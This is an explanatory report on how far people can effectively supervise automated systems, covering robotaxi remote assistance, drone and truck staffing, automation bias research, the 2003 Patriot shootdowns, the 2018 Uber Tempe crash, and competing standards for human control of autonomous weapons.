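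The distinction also affects how much delay a company can accept. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The same delay makes little difference when an operator is advising a stationary car about a closed road. The report found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Average one-way delays at the companies that disclosed them ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

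A wrong answer from a remote assistant can still be dangerous. All seven companies said their software would reject unsafe advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software was driving throughout, as Waymo's letter promises, so "advice" was an accurate term for the assistant's role. But regulators can learn little from that term about how much the assistant's answers matter.

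### Remote staff per robotaxi

Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, but its letter contains enough information for a rough estimate. About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

But many of those cars are parked or charging, and the ratio should count only vehicles in use. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, so the ratio is closer to 1:23, though it varies with the time of day.

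The estimate also implies that the average moving car would receive only 2.6 minutes of human attention an hour even if all 70 assistants worked without a pause, so the software must do nearly all the driving. But that is enough time for fifteen ten-second answers, so Markey is right to ask how often the cars need help.

Waymo says that its software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant answers, and that replies take seconds on average. Assistants answer one request and then return to a general pool, rather than being assigned to particular cars. This is the arrangement that sharply cuts waiting in the queueing example. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, the others take over its work.

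At $60 an hour, 70 assistants would cost about $2.60 per vehicle-hour, or $1.75 for each of the 400,000 paid trips Waymo provides in a week. About half of them work in the Philippines, and Markey criticises this on safety and security grounds. Even if the staff there cost nothing, Waymo would save only $1.30 per vehicle-hour compared with hiring everyone in the United States at $60 an hour. A rule requiring American staff would therefore do little damage to the economics of robotaxis.

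A rule requiring someone in the car would raise costs much more. In September 2026 Minneapolis was considering an ordinance that would put a paid safety monitor in each robotaxi (Rogelberg 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). Monitors would earn at least the minimum wage. At about $16 an hour, each would cost six times as much per vehicle-hour as Waymo's remote staff do in this estimate, and Waymo would probably still need the remote staff.

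Other companies disclosed fewer numbers but more about how they manage demand. Zoox, which Amazon owns, monitors how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it adds staff, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Removing cars protects the remaining passengers from long waits, but the company loses income.

Motional's letter shows how the work can change as software improves. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved the software's ability to change lanes and steer around things, that share fell to about 6%. The company did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show how much less help the cars need overall.

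A driverless fleet also needs staff other than remote assistants, so a ratio of 1:23 does not mean that one person has replaced 23 drivers. Waymo employs or contracts mechanics, cleaners, charging technicians and people who test the software on the road. When Motional's remote staff cannot solve a problem, the company may send someone to the car.

No federal standard limits the number of vehicles per remote assistant or requires companies to report it. Senator Edward J. Markey has announced legislation on where assistants work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting. A reporting rule would be the most useful for judging staffing, particularly if it covered the longest waits for an assistant as well as the average.

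### Driverless trucks

Remote operation is harder to justify economically for long-distance trucks than for taxis, because one truck driver already moves a large load. At 50 mph, the average driver's pay and benefits of $1.028 a mile come to about $51 an hour. A remote operator at $60 an hour would cost more than the driver if each truck needed its own. If one operator supervises five trucks, the cost falls to $12 per truck-hour, which already achieves most of the possible saving.

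Aurora's remote specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. They give it information or advice when it requests help, for instance at an unusual road closure, and the software acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody responds, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waiting for a specialist therefore delays the truck but should not cause an accident.

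Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania, three days one week and four the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so Aurora needs four people to keep one console staffed around the clock, before allowing for leave and sickness. Some of the specialists used to ride in the company's trucks as drivers. Aurora did not disclose how many trucks each specialist supports.

On a motorway, one specialist could supervise a very large number of trucks. If each truck needed three minutes of help every five hours, the basic formula would give 101 trucks per specialist, at a cost of about 60 cents per truck-hour. Raising the ratio further would save almost nothing, so the owner would do better to reduce how often a mechanic has to drive out to a truck stranded a hundred miles from the nearest depot.

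### Delivery drones

A delivery drone carries so little that each delivery can cover only a small labour cost. If a delivery takes 15 minutes of flying, an operator at $60 an hour adds $15 to its cost when supervising one drone, $3 when supervising five and 75 cents when supervising twenty. Few customers would pay an extra $15 to have a sandwich delivered, though they might pay 75 cents.

In the United States, the standard rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and to fly only one at a time, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Delivery companies have had to get special approvals to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

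In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. It would shift responsibility from individual pilots towards companies, which would appoint an operations supervisor and people to coordinate the flights. Under the simpler of two forms of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 active drones. This limit on fleet size does not determine how many people must watch the drones.

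According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, a CSIS analysis, Badgi (2026) expects the proposal to help delivery, inspection and emergency services if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes a conflict between these expected benefits and fears about safety.

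For staffing, the main difference between a drone and a robotaxi is that the drone cannot stop and wait for long. Suppose a storm forces twenty drones to divert, and each needs a minute of one operator's time and has enough battery to wait five minutes. The operator can reach six in time. Software has to find safe landing places for the other fourteen, so a company that wants the 75-cent delivery first needs drones that can land safely without help.

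## Whether a supervisor can intervene in time

An operator watching only a few vehicles may still be unable to stop an accident. A person who has a stop button has *nominal control* of a machine. They have *effective control* only if they can notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm happens. A supervisor on the loop has nominal control by definition. Whether that control is effective depends on how much time they have and what they were doing beforehand.

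### The time budget

The earlier condition for remote control used a single figure for the operator's response. Splitting it into steps gives

W > n + u + d + a + L

W is the warning time, from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when acting would still help. The times needed to notice, understand, decide and act are n, u, d and a. L is the round-trip link delay, which is zero for someone aboard.

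The deadlines here come from two fatal accidents. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. The official inquiry, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), estimated that a driver coming out of the last curve had 1.9 seconds to start braking hard enough to stop in time. In Kuwait in 2003, a US Army crew operating a Patriot, a ground-based missile system, mistook a British jet for an incoming missile and shot it down. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The times for the separate steps below are assumptions.

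| Step (seconds) | Driver in the car | Remote driver | Missile crew using its own screen | Missile crew that calls headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understand | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 | 50 |
| Decide | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Act | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Link delay | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **2.1** | **40** | **70** |
| **Time available** | **1.9** | **1.9** | **60** | **60** |

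The driver in the car can intervene with 0.4 seconds to spare, but only if they are already looking at the road. If the same driver worked remotely, a delay of 0.3 seconds each way, the top of the range that robotaxi companies reported to Senator Markey, would add 0.6 seconds and make the intervention too late.

The missile crew can finish within the minute if it relies on its own screen, but then it cannot tell if the screen is wrong. A call to headquarters might reveal the mistake, but it takes too long. Effective control therefore requires enough time to consult a source of information other than the machine being supervised.

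### Attention, deference and lost skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the first full explanation of why supervisors fail. It was mainly about industrial plants, where designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that operators were badly placed to do this job.

A supervisor may fail to intervene in time partly because attention fades when little happens. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Reliable software makes the problem worse. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simple flight simulator while software monitored the engines. They caught about four-fifths of the software's failures when its reliability varied, but only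 about a third when its reliability stayed constant.

Owners usually install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so a person cannot check each decision as it is made. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". People also tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. This *automation bias* is hard to train away because accepting the advice is usually right.

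Skills also decay when people seldom use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may no longer be skilled at manual control. That operator will normally have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time to prepare in this way.

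Later evidence suggests that some skills last better than Bainbridge feared. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. These weaknesses are a problem for remote supervision, where the operator mainly contributes judgement.

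### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

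People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits.

However, the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice from almost anyone. The results therefore show how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to rely on it, but not how often a competent operator would accept an obvious error.

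Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to answering that question in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

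| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which they rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

When the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They adjusted for practice scores because the cadets were much better at the task, which could by itself have explained the gap.

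Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including teaching about AI, may account for the difference. That is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Knowledge and experience of AI also had no significant effect of their own in the adjusted analysis. If training helped, it may have taught cadets to check evidence in general. Cadets did pay more attention to evidence than the public did. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public made almost no distinction between the two.

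Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some of them may have been confident in their first answer, but rejecting correct advice can be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Teaching operators to distrust machines would therefore prevent some accidents but cause others.

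These experiments leave out much of what makes supervision hard. Participants made their own judgement before they saw the advice, and they were busy throughout. A supervisor often sees the machine's conclusion first, after hours in which nothing happened.

### The Patriot shootings

A British Tornado jet with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.

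The Patriot then used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an electronic query friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the pilot and navigator did not know about. The battery could also have queried the aircraft using a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into its equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew did not have complete information about nearby aircraft.

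During that minute, the crew could know that the computer had classified the target as a missile and that the target had not answered. Without better links, the crew probably could not have learned that the target was a jet on a published route home. But the crew could have waited, and the Ministry of Defence found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

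*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found that the crew had followed its procedures, with no negligence. That seems fair, because waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile. A person approved the shot, but almost everything that person knew came from the system whose conclusion they were supposed to check.

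Adding more people did not solve this, because extra people add little protection if they share the same wrong information. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". It judged the protocol suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war in Iraq, where Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one in 5,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would identify friendly aircraft correctly 99.98% of the time and still produce about eight false alarms, nearly as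 many as there were real missiles. A crew that knew only the accuracy figure would trust the next alarm far too much.

The panel still considered the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Slower, more cautious crews might have saved the three airmen but missed a missile.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

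In Tempe, the supervisor sat behind the steering wheel, so intervening did not depend on a remote link. Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph on the night of 18 March 2018 when a woman began to push her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
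|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Still looking down |
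| 1 | Still holding off | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The operator had a clear view of the woman's position from the moment the software first detected her. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have looked there while rounding the curve, but found that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for the operator to prevent the crash.

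Uber's design depended on the operator much more than that alert suggests. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the software not to brake for one second after recognising an emergency, because false alarms might cause needless violent stops. After that second, if the braking it was permitted could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the severity. The operator was supposed to do the emergency braking, but the software gave her no sign that it had been failing for more than four seconds to identify what was ahead.

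She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a reliable system too little. Watching television is a more deliberate lapse than the fading attention in Bainbridge's paper, so the case is weak evidence of how a conscientious operator would have done. But Uber had good reason to expect such lapses. Its infrequent checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, and it had stopped sending a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

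### Cars without a driver to take over

If people supervise so badly, a human backup might add no safety. The best evidence for that view comes from Waymo's robotaxis. Kusano and colleagues compared the robotaxis' crashes with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The study covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

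The researchers took data on Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and data on human crashes from police records for the same areas. They left out motorways, allowed for minor injury crashes that never reach the police, and adjusted for how much Waymo drove in busier places. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

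The adjustments alone are unlikely to explain differences that large, although most of the researchers worked for Waymo. The study provides much less evidence about deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than one over the distance studied. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so a vehicle that outperforms it is not necessarily safer than a careful driver.

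The comparison is also between software and human drivers. To measure the value of a backup, a company would have to run the same software on the same roads with and without a person ready to take over. The net number of crashes a backup prevents per million miles would be

fs − g

A supervisor can prevent some of the software's crashes but can also cause others by taking over unnecessarily or badly. If an early prototype would crash ten times per million miles without help, a supervisor who prevents half of those crashes and causes 0.5 reduces the total by 4.5. If better software would crash only 0.5 times over the same distance, and the bored supervisor now prevents only 30% of those crashes, the supervisor prevents 0.15 crashes but still causes 0.5, a net increase of 0.35.

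These numbers are invented, but they show how a backup could help a prototype and make a mature system worse. Uber's test car clearly needed a working backup. Waymo's record shows that a company can do without a person at the wheel once its software is good enough on the roads where it operates. People still contribute, since Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that the cars can send while stopped. The result doesn't carry over to weapons, because no crash database can show whether the software picked the right target.

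### Remedies and how well they work

Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

The evidence from Tempe supports her. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British research group tested the car on a closed track with a moving dummy, it either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably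 before impact.

Reminding drivers to pay attention works less well. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable Volvo on a test track for half an hour, then put an obstacle in its path that the car would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers still hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that detects when drivers look away would have helped in Tempe, but it cannot detect when a driver who is watching the road trusts the car too much.

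Giving people some of the work back is more promising. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people supervise software that monitored simulated engines over three half-hour sessions. Those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session afterwards detected significantly more software failures than those who left it to the software throughout. Bainbridge had also suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. A remote centre could have its operators steer for part of each day, though this would use up some of the labour automation was meant to save.

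Displays that offer advice can make performance worse, as Cummings and Mitchell's scheduling aid did. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance had the same effect, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

Operators need a minimum workload as well as a maximum of about 70% busy time, because the operator in Tempe had almost nothing to do. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that monitored the driver. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem but published no figures on how much they helped.

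The changes to the Patriot are even harder to assess. Commanders stopped crews from using the fully automatic mode after the F/A-18 was shot down, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control alone would have done little for the Tornado's crew, because a person had already approved the shot. A working IFF reply would have prevented the shot, and the British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off.

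The simplest way to make a supervisor effective is to give them more time. When Uber returned to the road, it cut its top test speed from 45 mph to 25. A driver at 25 mph who saw the woman from the same distance would have had about 5.4 seconds to start braking, calculated by the same method that gives 1.9 seconds for the Tempe crash. A missile crew cannot slow its target, so it has to detect the target earlier or accept the risk of firing later.

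## What counts as human control over a weapon

A supervisor who has only seconds to stop a weapon will often fail. Commanders therefore exercise much of their control earlier, when they choose a target or limit what a weapon may attack. Governments have argued for more than ten years about how much control is enough, and two standards compete. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and campaign groups want a treaty to require *meaningful human control*. Under this standard, people must understand and limit a weapon's use of force and be accountable for it. The US Department of Defense, in its policy on autonomy in weapons (Directive 3000.09), asks for *appropriate levels of human judgment*.

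### Autonomy in moving and in attacking

The autonomous weapons that governments are trying to regulate are those that attack without a person choosing the target, whether or not they move by themselves. A fixed gun that fires at anything crossing a fence is an autonomous weapon in this sense, while a warship that crosses the Pacific by itself but cannot fire until a commander picks a target is not.

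Governments are discussing autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from a shared draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defines these as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The definition does not include steering, avoiding collisions or returning to base.

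The two kinds of autonomy are hardest to separate when software steers a weapon onto its target. Software that follows a particular tank picked by a person only guides the weapon, while software that works from a person's description of tanks chooses which one to destroy. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made the same distinction in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. By his account, the people planning an attack choose the target if they identify a particular formation, but not if they specify a class of targets and the system decides what to attack within it.

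In den Bosch also recorded that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its purpose. On that reading, an armed boat whose software can pick and attack targets is an autonomous weapon even if its owner always waits for a commander's approval. The builder would have to leave that ability out to keep the boat outside the definition.

### Approvals, vetoes and limits

People can control an attack by approving each target, which keeps them in the loop. They can hold a veto, in which case the weapon attacks unless they object. Or they can set limits before launch on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, then let the weapon operate without them.

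Approvals and vetoes differ most when jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. A weapon that needs approval then won't fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will, and the operator can't stop it.

Limits set beforehand keep working without a link. Suppose a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for t hours. Each square kilometre holds ρ civilian vehicles at the start, and k more arrive every hour. If the software mistakes a share q of them for targets and has enough ammunition, the expected number of wrong attacks is

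A(ρ + kt)q

The weapon would make four wrong attacks on average if it searched 100 square kilometres for six hours with an error rate of 0.5%, and each square kilometre had two vehicles at the start and one more each hour. Cutting the area to 10 square kilometres and the time to one hour reduces that to 0.15. Narrowing the type of target also helps, because fewer civilian vehicles look like tanks than like army trucks.

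These estimates are accurate only if the commander's figures for traffic and errors are. A limit on the number of attacks is cruder but more dependable. If the weapon may attack only once, it can make at most one wrong attack, even if the software is far worse than its makers believed. But no limit set before launch lets anyone react if refugees enter the area an hour later.

Governments disagree mainly about whether such limits are enough by themselves. In 2025 the chair of the talks asked them whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects and attacks a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks from Reaching Critical Will.

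### The two standards clause by clause

Neither standard requires a person to approve each attack. The table compares the ICRC's proposals with the Pentagon's directive.

| Clause | ICRC's proposals | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Not required | Not required |
| Understanding the weapon | Users must be able to anticipate and limit its effects | Trained operators must find its controls and status reports easy to understand |
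| Targets it may choose by itself | Only objects that are military by nature | Any lawful target, subject to review |
| Choosing people as targets | Banned | Not banned |
| Area and time | Limits on both | It must keep to what the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator |
| Testing | In realistic and varied conditions | In realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts |
| Who enforces it | States, under a treaty | The Pentagon itself |

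The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify when anyone must use that judgment. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the right level varies with the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control but can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

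Under the directive's main safeguard, senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator are exempt if they have no mode for selecting targets themselves. The current text dates from January 2023 and was still the Pentagon's policy in July 2026, when Just Security argued that its definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

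No single official text defines meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase in 2013, and supporters of the idea have since developed its meaning. *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, identifies users' understanding of a weapon's effects as a key part of such control. The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it.

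The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that people set off by their presence, or whose target description represents people. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

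The ICRC explains the second rule with the example of a bus. An army that uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers makes it a lawful target, but the bus may be back on its ordinary route when the weapon arrives. A tank's status changes less easily. The rule is therefore most useful when a long time passes between the last human decision and the attack.

"Meaningful" is as vague a word as "appropriate", but the ICRC's standard is stricter because of the clauses attached to it. The directive leaves most of the same questions to officials, who judge each weapon separately and generally do not publish their reasons. Those officials could impose every limit the ICRC wants, but the directive does not require them to.

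### Five hard cases

A ship's close-in defence gun meets both standards with little difficulty, although it leaves people the least time to act. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 km in five seconds, so nobody could approve each burst. The crew controls the gun by deciding when to switch it on and which speeds and directions it should treat as threats. Missiles are military by nature, and the directive exempts such defences from senior review if an operator supervises them.

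Even a narrow target description can match the wrong object. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The radar-hunting Harpy, for example, is limited by design to one attack, because it has one warhead, and to the few hours its fuel lasts. Under the ICRC's rules, a commander could use it against military radars, but not where it might mistake a merchant ship's radar for one. Under the Pentagon's directive, it is an autonomous weapon that does not qualify for the defensive exemption, so the Pentagon could approve it only after both reviews.

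The standards differ more if the munition searches for people. The ICRC would ban it, while the directive would require the same review as for a weapon that hunts radars. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in a South Korean news weekly, gives the example of software trained to recognise fighters with rifles. It may instead have learned to recognise people holding something long and thin, and so could attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. The weapon might also attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The law protects them, but a camera may not show the difference between them and other soldiers.

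Sea mines comply least with the ICRC's rules, yet the directive does not cover mines. A modern mine explodes when a ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure matches its settings, perhaps months after someone chose where to lay it. If it cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry, it fails the requirement to attack only objects that are military by nature. Navies can reduce the danger by announcing minefields and fitting timers that disarm the mines. A 1907 convention already requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

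Some mines do more than explode on contact. The American CAPTOR, now retired, sat on the seabed, listened for submarines while ignoring surface ships, and released a homing torpedo. It chose a target within a class, much as a loitering munition does, but the directive didn't cover it because it was called a mine. Any rule that classifies weapons by type instead of by what they can do has this weakness.

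An armed uncrewed submarine that is out of contact can lie in wait for a long time, like a mine, but it can also move. Suppose a navy sends one to watch an enemy port for 20 days, with orders to attack any warship of a certain class. The mission satisfies the ICRC's restriction on targets because warships are military by nature. Its length is still a problem, because during that time a ceasefire may begin, or a warship may surrender and still sound like a warship.

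The navy could reduce this risk by broadcasting a daily code that the submarine can receive without surfacing. The submarine's weapons would lock if the code did not arrive, so the navy could stop all attacks within about a day by withholding it. Without the code, the submarine might attack nearly three weeks after a ceasefire. But a missed broadcast would also disarm the submarine, possibly when the navy needs it.

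With that code, a small area and a limit of one attack, the submarine can reasonably be considered under human control, though the case is weaker than for a weapon that someone can call back at any moment. The directive's reviewers might accept it with fewer limits, but they would still have to be satisfied that it could stay within the time and area its commander intended, because it cannot refer uncertain cases to an operator while it is out of contact.

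An uncrewed fighter is easiest to classify if a person approves each weapon release, as someone did in the US Air Force's live-fire test of July 2026. Under the directive, such a weapon is semi-autonomous, and the ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons do not apply. If the aircraft also has a mode in which it chooses its own targets, it needs the Pentagon's senior review and falls within the draft definition as In den Bosch reads it.

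A live-fire test can show that an approval reaches the aircraft and that the weapon waits for it, but not that a pilot under attack would have the time or information to check the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 also approved its shot. An approval based only on the machine's own label may provide less meaningful human control than carefully chosen limits on a weapon that attacks without human approval. Rules that focus on the approval button would not address this problem, and automation bias makes the person pressing the button more likely to agree with the machine.

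### The draft text and what governments cut from it

The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, writing elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Their language on control weakened over that time. A November 2024 version banned using weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft listed limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks as ways to exercise control. It also still restricted the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but that clause was gone by July 2026.

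The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after further cuts in its last week. 한겨레21 compared the result with the draft of June 2026 and found that governments had removed:

- the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit;
- the limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself;
- the rule that only a person may make or approve substantial changes to a weapon's targets or mission;
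- the requirement that a weapon's workings be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Israel objected to the first of these because, in its view, the law requires commanders to make a reasonable estimate of harm from the information they have, not to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States said the clause repeated another one, which already required users to follow international law. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without anyone objecting. If the American argument is right, removing the clause changed no legal duty, since indiscriminate attacks remain illegal. But officials lost a test they could have applied to a particular weapon before using it.

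The dispute over predictability was partly about definitions. Russia, India and Israel found words such as "traceable" and "explainable" unclear, so a delegate from the University of Nottingham defined them, describing traceability as the ability to record and reconstruct what a weapon did. Türkiye said that nobody could demand absolute predictability from software that learns. Pakistan answered that it was not asking for that, but the disputed words were still removed.

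Governments even argued over word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", but the final report requires "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Pakistan and Portugal feared that a government could claim to meet the requirement when a machine controls itself. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control is the power to act on the answers by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

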